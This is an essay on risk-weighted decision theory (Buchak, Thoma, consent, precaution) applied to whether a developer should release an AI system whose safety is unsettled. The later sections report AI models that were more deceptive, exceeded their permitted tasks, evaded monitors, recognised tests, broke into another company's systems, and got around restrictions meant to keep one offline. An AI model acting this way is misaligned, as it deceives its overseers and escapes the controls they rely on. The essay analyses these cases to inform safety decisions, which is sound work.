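Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, imagines an acquaintance with a painful shoulder who is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm, leaving moderate pain, but would help a pulled muscle slightly, leaving mild pain. Suppose relief is worth 10, mild pain 5, moderate pain 4 and intense pain 0. Heat then has an expected utility of 5 and ice 4.5. With r(p) = p², heat is worth 2.5 and ice 4.25.

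Buchak thinks either choice is reasonable when you treat your own shoulder, but that you should give a stranger ice, whatever you would choose for yourself. If a pulled muscle is unlikely enough, you may give the stranger heat. With these numbers, heat is better on the risk-avoidant calculation once the probability of a spasm is above about 0.64, compared with 0.45 for expected utility.

She generalises this into a *Risk Principle*: when you choose for someone else, you should use their attitude to risk if you know it, and otherwise assume they have the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable. Some attitudes are consistent but too timid to be reasonable, such as that of a person who gives up many good things because she won't risk driving anywhere, so you needn't choose for a stranger as if they had such an attitude.

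Other preferences don't work like this. When you buy ice cream for someone whose tastes you don't know, it is sensible to choose the more popular flavour. But Buchak thinks you should still use the ice even if you know that most people would risk the heat and a sizeable minority wouldn't.

Her reason is that a person who does worse than he could have done is owed a justification, and a stronger one the worse off he ends up. If the heat leaves your acquaintance in intense pain, telling him that the heat might have brought relief sounds irresponsible. If the ice leaves him in moderate pain, you can say that heat might have made things much worse. You still owe him some explanation, though, so you can't ignore the better possibilities.

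Buchak then applies this principle to whole societies. Like the philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi, she asks what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing which member of society they will be. In one of her examples, a policy leaves 20% of people with a utility of 1, 50% with 4, 29% with 6 and 1% with 7, while another gives everyone 4. The first policy has the higher average utility, 4.01, but someone behind the veil who uses r(p) = p² values it at only 3.10 and so prefers the second. Buchak concludes that benefits to everyone should count, but benefits to worse-off people should count more.

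### Is caution the right default?

Johanna Thoma, in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), objects that Buchak hasn't justified the asymmetry between caution and boldness. A person who would have risked the heat can complain that you were too cautious, just as a cautious person can complain that you were too bold. Buchak's remark about justification partly answers this, but a bold person may not agree that worse outcomes need so much more justification. Thoma also discusses a later defence by Buchak, which treats choosing for a stranger as distributing benefits among his possible future selves, with priority to the worst-off. This explains the caution, but not why it should disappear when we learn that he likes taking risks, since his worst-off possible self would be just as badly off.

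Buchak can answer that the patient's own willingness makes a difference, because he has accepted the trade between his possible selves. That seems right if he has agreed to the treatment. It is less clear if we only know his preferences, and Buchak leaves open whether that is enough or whether the patient has to consent.

Thoma also asks why a decision-maker should use the other person's attitude to risk at all. In her example, one treatment is certain to take two years off a patient's life, and the other has a 10% chance of taking off eighteen. A cautious patient might choose the first, although the second has a smaller expected loss (1.8 years). Suppose a doctor gives him the second and he loses nothing. If he disliked the gamble itself, the doctor has still deprived him of something he cared about. But Buchak treats attitudes to risk as ways of pursuing what one wants, so on her view he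 has everything he wanted. Buchak therefore needs another reason for the doctor to use his attitude, such as respect for his right to run his own life.

Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, objects to the extension to whole societies, arguing that when a policy's results are uncertain, Buchak's method can recommend choices that go against everyone's preferences. In a small example, one policy gives Ann 3 and Ben 10.1, while another gives Ben 10 and tosses a coin to decide whether Ann gets 10 or nothing. With r(p) = p², the coin toss is worth 2.5 to Ann, so she prefers the first policy, and so does Ben. But someone behind the veil, with an equal chance of being either of them, values the first policy at 3 + (0.5² × 7.1) = 4.78 and the second, which offers a 0.75 chance of getting 10, at 0.75² × 10 = 5.63. The method is designed to protect the worse-off, yet it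 recommends the policy that gambles with Ann's welfare against her wishes.

Buchak's paper considers only policies whose results are certain, so she could reply that we should work out what each person's prospects are worth to them before we compare people. Doing so favours the first policy in this example. But Thoma points out that rules that always respect such unanimous preferences can conflict with choosing an option that is certain to turn out better.

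These difficulties affect Buchak's theory of society more than the Risk Principle she builds it on. If you know nothing about the man with the sore shoulder, ice still seems the better choice.

### Consent and compensation

Mary could avoid most of these problems by asking her brother. If he understands the risk and can refuse without penalty, his agreement makes the risk partly his own. He didn't agree to the risk merely by giving her the money, just as the shipowner's emigrants didn't agree to sail in a rotten ship by buying tickets.

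But a rule against imposing *any* risk without consent would forbid many ordinary activities. Driving to work slightly endangers every pedestrian on the way, and cooking with gas slightly endangers the neighbours. Drivers and cooks can't ask everyone affected for consent, and if they could, a single refusal would stop them. People also impose risks by staying at home, for example when a doctor decides not to drive to a patient.

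A more workable rule is to allow risks that nobody could *reasonably* reject. Most people gain more from living in a society with cars than they lose from the danger, and they endanger others about as much as others endanger them. The rule doesn't justify the extra risk the drug company imposes, because its patients gain nothing from it. Tobey Scharding, in *Contractualism and risk preferences* (2021), objects that people differ in their attitudes to risk, so some could reasonably reject the limits set by theories that use this rule. According to Thoma, Scharding would instead allow public risks that are acceptable to someone with the average attitude. That is easier to apply than Buchak's cautious default, but people who are more cautious than average would still have a complaint.

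Compensation lets people act without first asking everyone they put at risk. If the drug company had to pay its victims in full, it would bear the whole loss of 1,001 and would need a credence of 0.999 even if it cared only about money. If only one victim in ten can prove that the drug made them ill, the company expects to pay 100 plus the fine. Its threshold then falls to 101 / 102, or 0.990, so it will tolerate about ten times as much risk. Compensation works much better for a broken window than for a death, and someone who breaks another person's arm has still wronged them even after paying for the injury.

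### Precaution and the cost of waiting

Future generations can't consent to the risks imposed on them, and the people who endanger them won't be alive to compensate them. Governments often appeal to the Precautionary Principle in such cases. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, distinguishes a weak version, on which scientific uncertainty is no reason to forgo precautions against serious environmental harm, from a strong version, on which it is a reason to take them. Critics complain that the strong version is vague and unjustified, and that it takes only one kind of disaster into account, although every policy carries some risk of harm.

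Buchak would replace it with the Risk Principle. In her simplified model, a government can limit carbon emissions or allow them freely. Suppose drastic climate change is worth 0 under either policy and has a probability of 0.05 with limits and 0.3 without. If it doesn't happen, life is worth 6 with limits and 10 without. Expected utility favours free emissions (7 against 5.7), while risk-weighting with r(p) = p² favours limits (5.4 against 4.9). But if the limits were so expensive that life with them was worth only 5, their risk-weighted value would fall to 4.5, and the government should allow free emissions. The strong Precautionary Principle would support the limits in both cases.

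This assumes that the government has precise credences. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak distinguishes caution about bad outcomes from caution about unclear probabilities. Suppose a regulator can only place her credence in a drug's safety between 0.85 and 0.97, and her threshold for approval is 0.91. She can't tell from the threshold whether to approve the drug. If she dislikes unclear probabilities, she may decide as if her credence were 0.85 and withhold it.

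Withholding a drug can kill people too. Suppose that releasing a drug now, rather than after another year-long trial, would save 100 people if it is safe but kill 1,000 before anyone noticed if it is toxic. The regulator's credence that it is safe is 0.95. Releasing it now would save 95 people and kill 50 in expectation, so expected utility favours release. If she is risk-averse, with r(p) = p², she should wait, because release would require a credence of about 0.953. She should also wait if she maximises expected utility but counts a death caused by the drug as twice as bad as one caused by the delay, since the threshold is then 20/21, or about 0.952. Many people would weigh the deaths in roughly that way, but the patients who would die during the trial didn't consent to wait for it.

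Risk-avoidance does not always favour waiting, either. If a patient has a 0.1 chance of surviving without the drug and a 0.5 chance with it, the worst outcome is death either way, and even the most cautious reasonable person would take the drug. The regulator could let such patients volunteer for the trial while everyone else waits. They would know the risk and have the most to gain, and their results would help her decide whether to release the drug to less ill patients.

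## When is it rational to deploy a system whose safety is not settled?

A regulator can let a few volunteers take a new drug before she approves it for everyone else. People who decide whether to release a new AI system face a similar choice, often with less evidence and with more people at risk. Buchak's conditions for rational commitment are about people like Mary, so applying them to a release goes beyond what she proposes. They still suggest asking whether the developer is already confident, on good evidence, that the system is safe, how much further tests would settle, and what would be lost by waiting for them.

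### A test before release

Suppose Leah decides whether her company releases a new AI system. Counting everyone it affects, a safe release is worth 10, an unsafe one is worth −100, and not releasing the system is worth 0. Her credence that it is safe is 0.95. She could release it now, or first run a test that wrongly fails 10% of safe systems and passes 20% of unsafe ones. (All of these numbers are invented.)

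| | Safe, passes | Safe, fails | Unsafe, fails | Unsafe, passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leah's credence | 0.855 | 0.095 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Release now | 10 | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| Test, release only after a pass | 10 | 0 | 0 | −100 |

Since she could lose ten times as much as she could gain, she needs a credence above 0.91 to release the system. A pass would raise her credence to 0.99 and a fail would lower it to 0.70, so she should release it only if it passes. Her options have these expected utilities:

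- Release now: (0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × 100) = 4.5
- Test first: (0.855 × 10) − (0.01 × 100) = 7.55

If the delay from testing reduces the value of a safe release by *c*, testing first is worth 7.55 − 0.855*c*. This is less than 4.5 only if *c* is above about 3.6, more than a third of what a safe release is worth.

Now suppose Leah is risk-avoidant, with r(p) = p². Releasing now is worth −100 + (0.95² × 110) = −0.7, so she would rather cancel the system than release it untested. Testing first is worth −100 + (0.99² × 100) + (0.855² × 10) = 5.3.

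The same risk avoidance led Mary to commit to Andy without waiting for the investigators' report, which would hardly have reduced her chance of ending up with a guilty partner. If Leah waits, she is about as likely to lose a safe release as Mary was to lose an innocent partner, but her test reduces the chance of a disaster from 0.05 to 0.01. The disaster is also larger relative to what she could gain, so risk avoidance gives her more reason to wait.

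### What can tests settle?

Mary had worked with Andy for years. Nobody has a record like that with a new AI system, and its predecessor's record can mislead. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), it didn't release the successor because internal tests showed that it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. If Leah is confident mainly because her company's last system behaved well, she is more like someone who met Andy last week than like Mary.

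OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra knowing that it could be dangerous. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level in its safety rules. Such a system can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. OpenAI tightened its security and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements.

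OpenAI took the possibility that Astra was at the Critical level as a premise for planning, though it did not yet claim to believe that Astra was. The parent at the frozen lake does the same when she keeps the children off ice she thinks is sound. Acting on such a premise requires very little confidence if the precaution is a small burden. If stricter controls sacrifice 1 unit of value and would prevent a loss of 100, they are worth having once the credence that the system is dangerous is above 0.01.

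By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, but it judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence. In tests of whether people could trick the system into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while an earlier system, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also tempted both systems to break into the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing their assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to break in in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

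Other evidence was less reassuring. On the day of the release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Developers monitor such systems partly by reading the reasoning they write as they work, and Astra's was less likely to include incriminating information. Astra also sometimes evaded the monitors when testers instructed it to. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. Transformer, a publication about AI, adds that Astra was remarkably aware of when it was being tested, which raises the worry that it behaved well in order to pass.

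Even a test conducted honestly can miss a rare failure. If a system does something dangerous once in every thousand tasks, a test of 500 tasks has a 61% chance of finding nothing wrong (0.999⁵⁰⁰). In a million tasks after release, the system would fail about a thousand times.

If earlier tests are the main reason for thinking a system safe, the weakness of the tests is not a reason to release it without waiting for more of them, even though weak tests may meet Buchak's condition that the evidence against a claim would be inconclusive. Suppose Leah's credence was 0.8 before any testing, and the system then passed a test like the one above. Her credence should rise to 0.72 / 0.76 = 0.95. If she then learns that unsafe systems usually recognise the test and that 80% of them pass it, her credence should fall to 0.72 / 0.88 = 0.82, which is too low for a release. Mary's confidence in Andy, by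 contrast, came from years of working with him, so discovering that the investigators were unreliable would not have reduced it.

### The case for releasing

So far, not releasing the system has had a value of 0, which assumes that nothing happens while it stays in the laboratory. OpenAI argues that systems like Astra should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. If they can, withholding one leaves people open to attacks it could have prevented.

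If this makes not releasing the system worth −5, Leah needs a credence in its safety above only 95/110, or 0.86, for releasing it to be better than not releasing it. Testing first is worth 8.55 − 1 − (0.135 × 5) = 6.9, which is still better than releasing now, at 4.5, but she should skip the test if the delay would lose more than about 2.8 in value. So the benefits to defenders are a good reason to tolerate more risk and less delay, but not to skip a fairly reliable test that takes a few weeks.

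Caution also has drawbacks for the developer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the measures OpenAI took that summer delayed its research considerably, and that the extra monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the systems it covered. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including that of defenders.

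If Leah's company waits, it may also lose customers to a rival. That is hardly a loss to the world if the rival's system is equally good. The delay does more harm if the rival's system is less safe. This is a better argument for releasing hers, but every company can make the same argument about its rivals.

Testing is not always harmless either. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Suppose an unsafe system has a 5% chance of causing the full loss of 100 while Leah is testing it. Her credence that it is unsafe is 0.05, so this risk reduces the value of testing by 0.05 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.25. Testing is still much better than releasing now, but she has to judge whether the system is safe enough to test before judging whether it is safe enough to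 release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the Hugging Face incident and the early results on Astra as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards throughout training.

Governments deciding whether to restrict AI have a similar problem. The International AI Safety Report (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls it an "evidence dilemma". Early measures based on limited evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared. This description is fair, but weighing the two mistakes also requires some estimate of how bad each would be, such as Leah has.

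The case for releasing is usually weaker for a new version of an existing product. If the current system already provides most of the benefit, a safe release of its successor might add only 2. With a possible loss of 100, Leah would need a credence above 100/102, or about 0.98, that the successor is safe. OpenAI shelved the successor to GPT-6 Astra when Astra was less than a month old. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hoped to train later systems from the same base model, so it lost less than "shelved" suggests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as normal business, since users would not have liked the system. If so, safety and commercial interest both favoured shelving it, and we can learn little from the case about what the company would do if they conflicted.

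### Releasing in stages

Developers often give a few people access first, to try to get the benefits of both releasing and waiting. This resembles the trial period that Mary could have offered Andy. In Buchak's terms, it postpones the full commitment, because the developers keep the right to change their minds.

But a staged release isn't automatically better than a test. Suppose Leah gives the system to a tenth of its users first, and a tenth of the total gain or loss comes from this stage. If their use reveals exactly as much as her test would, she has in effect released the system untested to them and tested it before releasing it to everyone else. The plan is worth (0.1 × 4.5) + (0.9 × 7.55), or about 7.2, which is less than the 7.55 she would get by testing before releasing it to anyone.

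The first stage has to reveal something the laboratory can't. If it exposes 95% of unsafe systems instead of 80%, the plan is worth (0.1 × 4.5) + (0.9 × 8.3) = 7.9, and Leah should prefer it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case. The company let some of its staff use a system designed to work for long periods, and saw failures its existing tests had missed. It withdrew access, built new tests based on those failures, improved the system's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

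A developer can also give different users different versions of a system. A version that refuses to help with attacks may be safe enough for the public even when the full version isn't. OpenAI planned to offer Astra to the public, but at first gave only a small group of testers access to its advanced cybersecurity abilities, with plans to include more defenders later. Jeffrey's scientist had a similar reason to report a probability for the vaccine, so that the doctor and the vet could use different thresholds.

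David Robinson, who helped write OpenAI's safety rules and later left the company, thinks AI developers rely too much on releasing systems and fixing problems as they appear. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports that he wants them to operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds systems back when it needs to slow down.

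Robinson's criticism is strongest where the first failure could be very large. Leah assumed that an unsafe system would do only a tenth of the damage in the first stage. That is reasonable if the harm grows with the number of users, as it would with bad medical advice, but not if a single user could bring down a hospital network. If an unsafe system would cause the full loss of 100 in the first stage, withdrawing it later would not prevent that loss, and the plan would be worth at most 4.5.

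The right to withdraw a system is also worth little if nobody can use it in time. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a possible problem. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. On 20 September, according to Mint, an agent in training got around restrictions meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the training run. Nothing terrible happened, but an attack on a computer network can take less time than that.

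Some releases can't be withdrawn. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes two ways to deploy a system. A developer can run the system on its own computers and let people use it over the internet, or it can publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The developer can cut off access to a system it runs itself, but once it publishes the weights, anyone may have a copy, and it can't get the copies back whatever it later discovers. If Leah intends to publish the weights eventually, she should do it last, after the evidence from the earlier stages is in.

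She also needs to decide in advance what would make her go back a stage. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes an armed drone that normally identifies targets with the help of its cameras, a human operator and intelligence reports. If it loses its communications and has only its cameras, it may no longer have enough justification to attack and may have to withdraw. Devitt draws on general theories of knowledge, not Buchak's account, but the example suggests that Leah should go back a stage if the system is used in conditions she hasn't tested. If customers start using it to run power stations, for instance, she can no longer rely much on her credence of 0.95.

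### Who has to understand the evidence?

In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, companies set out their reasons for thinking a system safe in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters for the same reason it does with Devitt's drone.

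On the day the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra became public, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain training runs for their most advanced systems. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings behaviour hard to predict. The guidelines concern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they don't cover the release of a finished system.

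Some of the proposals address the problem that people who want to go ahead are poor judges of the evidence, like Clifford's shipowner, who talked himself out of his doubts. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, explains that someone from another team would look for flaws in the safety case, estimate the risk separately and write a dissenting report. The training team would have to answer it. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist would then review the case, and any one of them could stop the run.

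Giving each reviewer a veto makes the group more cautious than any one of its members. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of noticing that a training run is unsafe and a 10% chance of wrongly stopping a safe one. If their judgements are independent, together they will stop 87.5% of unsafe runs but also 27% of safe ones. In practice, the reviewers work for the same company and read the same documents, so they may well miss the same things.

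The people who approve a system may also fail to understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that a safety case no longer shows that anyone understands the system. People used to have to understand a system to write a good safety case, but now they work under time pressure and may use AI to write coherent-looking documents that nobody has thought through.

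Barrett and colleagues want the decision-maker to show that she understands four things: the argument that the system is safe, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and why this is the right decision to consider. The last is easy to overlook. Leah might know everything relevant to releasing the system this month but never have asked whether to release only a restricted version.

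They propose two documents. The first, an "Understanding Basis", explains why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. It has to show that the argument is coherent, rests on evidence, and either agrees with outside sources or explains why it doesn't. It must also identify "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are useful because they leave out or distort the truth, such as the exaggerated width of roads on a map. Assessors have to check that these are true enough for the decision. They should also be suspicious of an argument that seems too coherent, since its author may have left out awkward facts.

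In the second document, a "Personal Understanding Statement", the decision-maker states that she understands enough to decide. She should be able to reason about each of the four things, explain it, predict what would follow if something changed, challenge it, and say how it might need revising. Barrett and colleagues suggest testing her, for example by checking whether she spots the flaw in a plausible piece of AI-generated analysis. She needn't understand every detail, but where she relies on someone else, she must say why that person deserves her trust.

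Leah also lists what she doesn't understand and says whether the decision depends on it. She may not know how one of the tests works, and this may not matter if she has good reason to trust the result. But her decision does depend on her engineers' assumption that the system behaves in use as it does in tests. If she doesn't understand why they assume this, she has to find out, rely on someone she has good grounds to trust, or not go ahead.

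Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. The danger was that the agent might secretly pursue its own aims. They also tried it on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument that building superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They report that the method was usable, and that looking for gaps in understanding led them to change the system and the decision as well as the argument. But they played the roles themselves and did not give any decision-makers the tests they had devised for them, so there is little evidence yet that the method improves decisions.

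A test of understanding would make Clifford's duty of inquiry more definite, because a reviewer could check whether Leah had fulfilled it. But understanding a risk doesn't make it acceptable. The shipowner with a credence of 0.6 might have passed every test of how well he understood his ship.

### Promising not to release

Leah may also understand the evidence and release the system anyway. Suppose her company would bear only 10 of the 100 lost in an unsafe release, and other people would bear the remaining 90. After a failed test, her credence that the system is safe is 0.704. Counting only the company's own gains and losses, releasing it is worth (0.704 × 10) − (0.296 × 10), or about 4.1. To hold itself to the test result, the company would have to attach a penalty of more than 4.1 to breaking its word. Buchak gives vows the same function, though here the company vows *not* to take the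 risk.

Her argument from risk-avoidance can support such a promise too. Suppose Leah is risk-avoidant and has only a weak test, which wrongly fails 10% of safe systems but passes 80% of unsafe ones. She starts with a credence of 0.95, and has three plans to choose from:

- Release now: −0.7
- Release if the system passes: −100 + (0.96² × 100) + (0.855² × 10) = −0.5
- Don't release, whatever the test shows: 0

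The third plan is best. But if the system passes the test, Leah's credence rises to 0.9553. Releasing it is then worth −100 + (0.9553² × 110), or about 0.4, so she will want to release it. She therefore has reason to bind herself against the release in case a weak test reassures her too easily, just as Mary had reason to bind herself to Andy in case a weak report frightened her into leaving. A penalty of more than 0.4 for releasing the system would be enough to deter her.

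Mary's early commitment never conflicted with expected utility theory, but Leah's promise does, because on that theory releasing the system now is worth 4.5. A critic of risk-weighting can therefore approve of Mary's commitment and reject Leah's promise. The company that bears only a tenth of the loss needs a penalty simply because its interests differ from other people's, so that example doesn't depend on risk-weighting.

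Promises can also help when each company would wait if the others did. Suppose Leah maximises expected utility and again has the better test. If her rivals wait too, her loss from delay is only 1, and testing is worth 6.7. If they don't, people will turn to their less safe systems, her loss from delay is 5, and testing is worth 3.3, less than the 4.5 she would get by releasing now. Like the passengers on James's train, the companies may all act in a way none of them wants, here by releasing without waiting, because each expects the others to do so.

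OpenAI makes a similar argument for shared rules. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before going past a limit, and the limits could rise as safety techniques improved. OpenAI said it had paused training even though this hurt its competitive position and it did not know whether other companies had comparable standards. Anthropic, a main rival, delayed the first stage of training for new systems by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

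The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits. In a filing that asks a court to halt the development of ChatGPT, Florida's attorney general claims that OpenAI has in effect asked the government to "tie them to the mast", as Ulysses' crew tied him so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Ulysses' crew could see whether the ropes were tight, but the government might not be able to check whether OpenAI is keeping to the limits. OpenAI suggests basing the limits partly on how well a system predicts text, and InfoCom reports that the company's published figures come from its own internal code and that outsiders can't verify them.

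Outside assessors could help with this, provided they have enough access. Altman promised in September that OpenAI would accept independent evaluators with the same access as employees. In November it signed agreements with four organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the agreements fall short of the promise, because each assessor receives only the access OpenAI thinks its task needs. One assessor, Apollo Research, will publish its findings. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable.

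A promise not to release a system must also be able to end. A company that promised never to release a system, whatever it learned, would be in as bad a position as someone who had vowed to stay with a forger. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a more flexible arrangement, in which a system moves from research to staff use, and then to public release, only after a safety review at each stage. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it needed more time to meet its safety standards, which leaves it free to release a later version that meets them. That freedom is reasonable if new evidence shows that the later version is safer. But if the company lowers the standard once it has a system it wants to sell, it does what the promise was meant to prevent.
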